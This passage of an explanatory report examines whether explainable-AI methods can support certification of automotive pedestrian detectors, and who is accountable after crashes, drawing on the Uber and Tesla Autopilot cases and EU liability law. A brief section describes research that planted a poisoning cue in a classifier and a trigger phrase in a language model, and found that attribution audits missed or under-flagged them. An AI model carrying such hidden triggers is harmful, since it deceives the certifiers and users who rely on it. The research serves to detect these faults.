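When a system with SMIRK's design acts, the driver has less than four seconds, which is too little time to study a heat map. A warning light for a blocked camera would be more useful.

### An explanation is not yet a justification

An explanation describes how the model reached its output, while a justification gives grounds for believing that the output is safe to act on. For example, the explanation that a detector reported a person because of stripes could be accurate and still be a good reason to distrust the detector. If a lidar also registers an object in the same place, that helps justify braking even if nobody knows how the detector reached its answer.

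An assurance case needs justifications, and an explanation can support a justification only with a further argument. For example, the argument might be that a detector relies on the outline of the body and that the outline will still be visible at night.

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, a paper on explainable AI (XAI). One expert argued that the only true explanation of an AI system is its complete calculation. Engineers could print every multiplication the detector performs, but nobody could follow it. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so someone has to check that the omission does not mislead.

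### Dividing a score among parts of a picture

Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input. SHAP, one of the most widely used, applies a rule from game theory for sharing a payment fairly among people who earned it together. For example, if the detector gives a score of 0.8 to a person on a crosswalk, SHAP divides the difference between that score and a baseline score among the parts of the image.

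1. Divide the picture into parts, here the upper body, the legs and the stripes.
2. Choose a way to hide a part, such as painting it grey.
3. Run the detector on all eight combinations of hidden and visible parts.
4. Starting with everything hidden, reveal the parts one at a time and note how much each raises the score. Do this for all six possible orders.
5. Average the increases for each part.

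Suppose step 3 gives these scores.

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Stripes only | 0.3 |
| Upper body, legs or both | 0.6 |
| Stripes with upper body, legs or both | 0.8 |

The stripes add 0.2 in every order. Whichever half of the body appears first adds 0.5 and the other half adds nothing, so each half averages 0.25. The three attributions add up to 0.7, the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden.

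With 100 parts there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, so in practice programs estimate the averages from a sample. Two runs on the same picture can therefore give slightly different results. The choice of grey also matters, because the detector's training pictures may not have included a person with a grey rectangle for legs.

Occlusion, a simpler method, hides one part of the full picture at a time. Hiding either the upper body or the legs leaves the score at 0.8, because the other is enough. Hiding the stripes lowers the score by 0.2. Occlusion therefore ranks the stripes first and gives the person no credit, while SHAP ranks the stripes last. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things.

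In practice, different methods often explain the same decision differently, and it is unclear which explanation is true. Fresz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues that calls this the disagreement problem.

### Faithfulness to the computation

An explanation counts as evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. In a deletion test, engineers hide parts of a picture one after another, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. The faster the model's score falls, the more faithful the explanation is supposed to be.

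In the crosswalk example, neither method does clearly better on the test. Hiding the part that occlusion ranks first lowers the score to 0.6, while hiding the part that SHAP ranks first leaves it at 0.8. Hiding the top two parts lowers the score to 0.3 with SHAP's ranking, because both halves of the body are then hidden, but leaves it at 0.6 with occlusion's.

Engineers can also check that the attributions add up to the right total. This catches calculation errors, but an explanation that credited the whole 0.7 to the sky would also pass. According to *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), established tests of faithfulness typically need known correct attributions or artificial data, or examine only one model, which limits their use on real data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed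 new explanation methods, a third of which evaluated them only anecdotally.

### Stability, and models that agree for different reasons

A stable explanation changes little when the input changes little. If making one pixel slightly brighter moves the heat map from the person to a lamp post while the score stays at 0.8, a certifier can't rely on the map. Some experts in the study by Fresz and colleagues had encountered methods whose results they could not reproduce.

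Explanations can also change when developers retrain the model. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify which nearby object had caused a car's action, such as steering left, in 2,131 real road scenes. The models used descriptions of distance, movement and position instead of pixels. For each scene, the researchers used SHAP to rank the features by importance, then measured how well similarly accurate models agreed on the ranking, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order). Agreement averaged 0.32 among 100 tree-based models and 0.07 among 32 neural networks. Random rankings from 32 models would average about 0.03, so the networks barely agreed. When the models were right, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.14. Agreement was also higher on the few most important features.

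Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Spieker and colleagues point out that a person on a crosswalk and a ball rolling into the road are both good reasons to stop, but they could not distinguish equally good reasons from bad ones in their data.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compared heat maps from four attribution methods and found that image-classification networks with different random starting weights often relied on markedly different parts of the image, despite similar accuracy.

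In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared only models that gave identical yes-or-no answers, using 24 data sets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as trees and linear formulas, while models of the same kind agreed closely. This seems at odds with the results for neural networks, but Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the paper's theory does not cover some of the variation among networks of the same kind.

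Conflicting explanations need not mean that the method is faulty. For a model that simply adds up weighted features, SHAP's attribution for feature j is

wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's weight and xⱼ its value. Suppose legs and stripes always appear together, in half of the training pictures. Model A has a weight of 2 on legs and 0 on stripes, and Model B has the reverse. For a picture with both, A's attributions are 1 for legs and 0 for stripes, and B's are 0 and 1. The models agree on every picture in the data, but only A will find a person away from a crosswalk. The explanations conflict because the models really do differ.

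A manufacturer ships one set of weights, so it only needs to explain that set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large group of equally good models. The manufacturer therefore has to produce new explanations after retraining, just as it has to produce new stress-test results.

### Can an explanation reveal a fault?

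An explanation can be faithful and stable without helping to find faults. The direct test is to plant a fault and check whether the explanation reveals it.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, did this with a program that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. They added a rare cue to a growing share of the widely forwarded training messages, so that the program learned to rely on it. An attacker who added the cue to any other message could then get it misclassified 88% of the time, up from 28%. Accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89%, because the cue made the task easier. The change did show in the attributions, whose distance from a reference profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18, broadly in step with the attacker's success.

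This is encouraging, but the poisoned program would still have passed, because Shakhovska and colleagues set the acceptable limit for that distance at 0.20. The comparison also needs a trustworthy reference, which a company that buys a poisoned model doesn't have.

When researchers planted a trigger phrase in a language model, the attribution-based explanations did not reveal it because the audit used only ordinary messages, none of which contained the phrase. Reassuring heat maps are similarly weak evidence that a detector has no hidden fault.

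A suspicious heat map is more useful, because engineers can investigate it. If it highlights the stripes, they can paint the stripes out of 1,000 pictures and count how many more people the detector misses. A certifier can check that count without trusting the attribution method. This fits the experience of several of the experts, who told Fresz and colleagues that they had found errors during development using explanations.

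### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a leading advocate of avoiding opaque models in high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model, whose rules a person can read, would work. One reason, for which Spieker and colleagues cite work by Rudin and others, is that an interpretable model needs no separate explanation tool that could mislead its users.

The principle works well for parts of the braking system. Dividing distance by closing speed does not require a neural network, and the lidar guard described earlier uses readable geometry to detect obstacles. The principle is much harder to apply to recognising people in pictures, because nobody has a readable rule for doing so.

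People may still be unable to understand a model that is interpretable in principle. Spieker and colleagues call their tree-based models interpretable, but say that trees large enough to perform well may need the same explanation tools as a neural network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tries to extend the approach to much larger models by building interpretability into training, which also limits the models that training can produce.

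### Checking the output instead

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that in some applications it doesn't matter how a system produced its answer or explanation, as long as the answer passes an independent check. For example, a learned program can propose a schedule, a plan or code, and conventional tools can then verify it.

A check can also use the explanation. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and outputs the explanation that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a conventional checker can reject any decision whose counterfactual breaks the bank's policy. Bloomfield and Rushby urge caution because such explanations can be manipulated.

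A reliable output check is better for assurance than an explanation because it directly supports a claim about safety. But this option is available only if engineers can build such a check, and for the detector they would need to find another way to perceive the road.

### Certifying the explanation as well

Shakhovska and colleagues take the opposite view, that tests of predictions can never be enough and that explanations need certification of their own. Their argument rests on a theorem about two models, f and f′, where

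f′(x) = f(x) + W × v.

Here v is a feature of the input that is zero in every certification example, and W is a large weight. For the detector, v could stand for a jacket pattern that appears in no test picture, with W negative enough that the detector misses anyone who wears it. The two models give the same answers on all the test pictures, so no statistic based on those answers can distinguish them. In the numerical example, the models gave identical results in certification, but their accuracy in use was 82% and 41%. An explanation that measures how sensitive the score is to v does distinguish them.

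The theorem is correct, but it assumes that certifiers use only the model's answers on examples drawn from the certification conditions, and that a dormant feature such as v exists. Shakhovska and colleagues say they constructed v to prove a point and do not claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature. They also show that the result nearly holds for a feature that is almost dormant.

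The assumption about certifiers is the more restrictive one. A tester who adds the jacket pattern to a picture will discover the problem from the score alone. SHAP and occlusion can also work by altering pictures and recording scores, without access to the weights. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on sampled test data, but it gives weaker support to the paper's conclusion that nobody can certify a closed model against such faults before deployment.

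Access to the weights does not guarantee finding the fault either. If the network contains the term max(0, v − 0.5), small changes in v do not affect the score when v is zero, so sensitivities measured on ordinary pictures would also not reveal the fault.

Comparing explanations may still give early warning of some problems. When Shakhovska and colleagues removed the smallest 70% of the weights from a text classifier, its attribution drift reached 0.26, above their limit of 0.20, but the classifier still passed their check of prediction reliability. It failed that check only when they removed 85%. A carmaker could likewise compare the detector's heat maps before and after converting it to 8-bit numbers, without needing labelled pictures. However, the result comes from one kind of text classifier, and a changed explanation does not prove that the detector has become less safe.

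### What certifiers, regulators and pilots want

Most of the experts in the 2024 study expected explanations to play at most a supporting role in certification. Some thought other measures, such as performance thresholds, would matter more. Others thought explanations should be part of certification because they help to find defects, but only as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. The sample was small and came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but these doubts deserve weight because the experts all knew the field of explainable AI, and many worked in it and so had reason to favour its methods.

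Two of them pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct. An attribution method can produce wrong evidence even when everyone is honest, and better heat maps would not solve this problem. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee the explanation, which is hardly possible at present, or certifiers have to learn enough about the method to check it.

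Fresz and colleagues report that the car standard ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model's decisions are based on relevant data, and that developers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail test. Such a test needs a measure, but almost all the experts thought explainability was not truly measurable, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more hopeful about certification, but they too warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need to be validated for faithfulness and stability.

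In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to list who besides the end users needs explanations, state what each group needs, and document the methods that will provide it. The explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs and help detect remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. EASA mentions heat maps as one possible method for image networks, but these objectives set no minimum for faithfulness or stability. EASA also wants the system to give a confidence level for each output. That may be more useful in operation than a heat map, because conventional code can act on a well-calibrated number. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

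The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. In statements that Halldale quotes, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also says that labelling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding than other systems require.

Manufacturers can meet the demand for tracking by recording each input, output and software version, and making inference repeatable enough to replay. The demand for understanding is harder to meet. If understanding means being able to follow the processing from input to output, the association's rule would exclude any neural network as large as the pedestrian detector. If it means knowing what the network relies on and where it fails, engineers can partly provide it, mostly through stress tests they choose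 with the help of explanations.

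## Who answers for a failure

After a crash, the injured person, the police and the regulator want to know who is accountable, meaning who must explain the outcome and answer for it, for instance by compensating the victim or recalling the product. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) summarises the European Commission's expert guidelines on accountability, which say that outsiders must be able to audit the data, algorithms and design, and that people must have a clear way to obtain redress.

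Accountability differs from causal responsibility, moral blame and legal liability. Suppose a chip supplier's update slows the pedestrian detector, and the car brakes too late. The supplier is causally responsible, because the crash would not have happened without the update. It deserves moral blame only if it should have known better, perhaps because it skipped a timing test. A court may hold the carmaker legally liable even if the carmaker did nothing wrong. The carmaker is also accountable, because it sold the car and has to explain what happened, whatever the cause.

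### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone can. The manufacturer answers for the design and the operator answers for misuse.
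3. With a learning machine, neither of them can predict its behaviour even in principle, because that depends on what it learns.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of what the machine does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to live with harms for which nobody is responsible.

The third premise is most plausible for machines that keep learning in use. The pedestrian detector stops learning before the car goes on sale, so the manufacturer can test the exact weights it ships. The manufacturer still cannot predict which people the detector will miss.

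The first premise demands more foresight than responsibility normally does. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite without having predicted the day it would happen, because the owner knows that dogs bite and can keep the dog on a lead. Likewise, a manufacturer that accepts SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians has chosen a miss rate, a top speed and a guard, and can answer for those choices without having foreseen any particular miss. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice explicit for American defence systems by counting a system as assured only once the relevant stakeholders have accepted its assurance case.

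Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, does not depend on the first premise, so any gap concerns blame more than compensation. Some gap remains, because everyone may have tested carefully and the detector may still miss someone in a way nobody had reason to expect. But the same can happen with conventional software. A more common difficulty is probably that several parties contributed to the failure and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

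### Blame and the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, observed in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the human operator closest to it, even if that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

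Uber settled with members of the dead woman's family within two weeks of the 2018 crash. In March 2019 the county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. No court ruled on Uber's decisions to have its software discard an object's history when the object's label changed or delay emergency braking by a second.

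Vasquez may still bear some blame, since the crash investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Elish's point is about how much of the blame she should bear. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months before the crash, and people are known to be bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested that juries might be more willing to blame the designers than the flawed users when a company markets its system as a step towards autonomy.

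### Five parties and one missed pedestrian

Suppose the braking system fails to stop the car for someone in its path. One company supplied the training images, another trained the model, a third supplied the chip and its software, a fourth built the car, and a driver was at the wheel. Each of the four causes of trouble lets several of these parties blame someone else.

| Cause | What happened | Who did what |
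|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The detector does well on average and badly at night | The data supplier delivered what the developer ordered; the developer met the accuracy target; the carmaker set a target with no separate limit for night |
| Underspecification | Another random seed would have given a detector that found the person | The developer followed its contract; the carmaker never asked for a test in fog |
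| Numerical non-determinism | The score was just above the threshold on the test bench and just below it in the car | The chip supplier's software changed the last digits; the carmaker chose the threshold |
| Deployment effects | Converted weights and a dirty lens both lowered the score | The chip supplier's tool converted the weights; the carmaker approved them; the driver did not clean the lens |

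In every row, an attentive driver might have braked in time, so the companies can all point to the driver as well.

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for a party's conduct. This test can give odd results when small effects combine. Suppose the detector would score the person at 0.52 with its original weights and a clean lens, and the car brakes when the score is above 0.50. If the conversion and the dirt each lower the score by 0.015, the car brakes with either one alone, at 0.505, but not with both, at 0.49, so both are but-for causes. If each lowers the score by 0.03, the car would still have failed to brake with only one of them present, so under this test neither the chip supplier nor the driver caused the harm.

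Courts have other tests for such cases, but someone still has to find out which case it was by rerunning the detector on the same picture, changing one thing at a time.

### Reconstructing one decision

An investigator who wants to repeat the detector's calculation exactly needs a record of everything that could have affected it.

| Record | Why it matters | Can a car log it? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures | They are the input | For the last half-minute, yes; for every drive, hardly |
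| Weights | Retrained weights are a different component | Yes, as a checksum, if the manufacturer keeps the file |
| Software versions | A new compiler, driver or build can change the output | Yes, as short identifiers |
| Hardware state | Heat delays answers, and faults corrupt them | Partly; silent arithmetic errors leave no trace |
| Random seeds | Some programs draw random numbers | Yes, in a few bytes |
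| Batch conditions | Batch size can change the order of addition | Yes, as one number per batch |
| Timing | A correct answer may have come too late | Yes, as a time stamp at each stage |

Camera images take up nearly all the space in a car's recorder. A camera that delivers ten images a second, each 1,280 by 960 pixels with one byte per pixel, produces about 12 megabytes a second, or 44 gigabytes an hour. The car can instead keep only the last 30 seconds, about 370 megabytes, and save them permanently when something triggers the recorder. A collision is an easy trigger, but a near miss is a poor one because a car that failed to detect the pedestrian also fails to detect the near miss.

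The detector's results take up much less storage. Twenty boxes per picture, each with six four-byte numbers, come to about 17 megabytes an hour. These records are enough to establish what the detector reported, and the NTSB used similar ones to build its timeline of the Uber crash. Investigators would use an exact replay to find out what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the original weights would have detected the person.

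An investigator also needs records from before the sale. Lugo and Davis call for an inventory of AI components that covers where the data came from and how developers configured the training. For the braking system, it should also include the training seed and the results of the candidates the developer rejected.

Cano Córdoba proposes a way to compare what a program did with what it could have done. Let p be the chance of a collision under the car's actual program, and let p_min and p_max be the lowest and highest chances that any program could have produced from the same situation. The program's agency is p_max − p_min, and its "intention quotient" is

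(p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min).

If the chances are 32%, 2% and 42%, agency is 40 percentage points and the quotient is 0.75, so the program's behaviour was much closer to the worst available than to the best. The result depends on assumptions about how the pedestrian would have moved, and it can't show whether the problem began with the data, the chip or the tracker.

### What the law requires cars to record

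American rules do not require carmakers to install event data recorders, but they specify what a recorder must store if a car has one. For years this included speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on, recorded twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. A December 2024 rule increases this to ten times a second for 20 seconds and gives carmakers time to comply.

Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to have event data recorders, which store data such as speed, braking and the activation of safety systems. An investigator can therefore learn whether the emergency brake acted, but not what the detector reported. United Nations rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways also require a record of whether the driver or the system was in control and which software version was running, but these rules do not apply to an ordinary emergency brake.

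The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system in use. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, and it does not mention weights, seeds or batch sizes. Its high-risk requirements apply to car brakes only indirectly.

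A simple record can settle who was in control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a car that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. Investigators found, without needing to replay a neural network, that the driver had overridden the car's driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented court case about such a system arose from a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He had pressed the accelerator and taken the car to 62 mph, above the 45 mph that Autopilot allowed on that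 road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but sounded no warning and did not brake. It hit the parked vehicle, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

The failure therefore came after detection. An expert for the plaintiffs could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed independently, because the systems depended on each other in opaque ways. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless sent the case to a jury. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries, and an injury can have several such causes.

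The defects they alleged were mostly design decisions. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its own manual described as unsuitable for it. The car had also locked McGee out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, but he could often restore it by stopping, shifting into park and shifting back. Bloom had dismissed the claim of defective manufacture, according to a later order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), so the jury did not have to find that this car differed from others of the same model.

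In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million and punitive damages at $200 million, according to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, which CBT News breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. With the punitive damages, Tesla owed about $243 million.

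The two sides had fought for years over the car's record of the crash. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers soon after the impact, then marked its local copy for deletion. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy too. Tesla said it could not find the data. In October 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from a copy of the car's computer, and also found proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said the data had been on its servers all along. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld it, but ordered the company to pay the cost of retrieving it.

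The two sides still disagreed about who was responsible after the data were recovered. The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in less than two seconds and about 1.3 seconds, respectively. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. McGee had conceded that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending, which can be true even if an attentive driver would have had time to react.

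Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because it considered the evidence about the data dispute prejudicial. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation.

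The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that no car of 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature. It also warns that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused more false alarms. This is a serious objection to one of the three features the plaintiffs wanted, as the tests of guards that stopped for obstacles beside the lane showed. It is much weaker against the other two, restricting Autopilot to suitable roads and watching the driver with a camera, because neither makes a car brake for no reason.

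### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

Software now counts as a product, and a defective component makes both its manufacturer and the carmaker liable. The developer of the detector and the supplier of the chip clearly fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the data supplier does, because the training pictures are not in the car. The victim can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover some of it from the others. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the carmaker's design or instructions.

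A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with an emergency brake, they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The existence of a better product, including a later update, is not enough to prove a defect.

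The carmaker can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the car safe. It could therefore be liable if electric scooters become common and it never retrains a detector that misses their riders. It has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would be difficult to use for a weakness in fog, because researchers have known since at least 2020 how to look for one by retraining and stress testing.

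The rules on proof matter most for learned components. The Directive, as quoted in National Law Review, justifies these rules on the grounds that manufacturers have expert knowledge and more information than the people they injure.

1. The victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results.
2. If the carmaker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective.
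3. If the evidence is too complex for the victim to prove the case, but a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever of these the victim can't prove.
4. The carmaker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the Directive, unlike in the Florida case, a driver's share of the fault does not reduce what the carmaker owes a pedestrian injured by a defective car. Tesla would have been liable for all of the compensation instead of 33%, although European courts usually award far smaller sums and the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

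Member states have to put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three had finished.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
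| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the first row may now be incomplete. A directive normally can't impose duties on a private company by itself. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim may have to sue under the old national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

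National versions also differ. Finland and Sweden proposed wording that could make it easier to qualify for the presumption about complex evidence, but Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects court decisions to take some time to clarify the rules, because the rules apply only to new products.

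### Do courts need a replay?

One could object that courts do not need details such as seeds, batch sizes and rounding, because they decide cases on much less. The Florida jury reached a verdict although nobody could say which system had failed. Under the Directive, a victim in Europe may win without proving exactly what went wrong. Courts have always had to decide on incomplete evidence, such as skid marks, which do not show exactly how a crash happened.

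The objection is largely right about compensating victims. A family whose relative was killed by a car that did not brake shouldn't have to find the faulty weight among 7.5 million. A replay could show that the detector missed someone, but a detector that meets a 7% limit is expected to miss some people, so the court would still have to decide whether selling such a car was acceptable.

The Florida case also shows how much some records matter. The plaintiffs spent years seeking the snapshot, which recorded the outputs of the detector and planner. Those outputs gave the jury a detailed account of what the car had detected, without anything close to a bit-exact replay. Requiring carmakers to save such outputs, along with the last images and the software version, would help courts far more than requiring the system to reproduce its arithmetic exactly. The retention period also matters, because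 the Directive gives victims three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

Companies need more exact records when they divide the cost of compensation among themselves. A carmaker that has paid a victim may try to recover the money from the chip supplier, which will ask for proof that its conversion tool caused the failure. Carmakers also need good records to rebut a presumption that their product was defective. Such a presumption does not help a criminal court, which must establish what a particular person did or neglected to do.

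Compensation can also end a case before anyone has explained the failure in public. In *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Tesla settled a lawsuit in September 2026 over a Model S that had hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on. The crash killed the driver and badly injured his brother. The terms are confidential, there will be no trial, and the case has not shown other drivers why the car did not stop.
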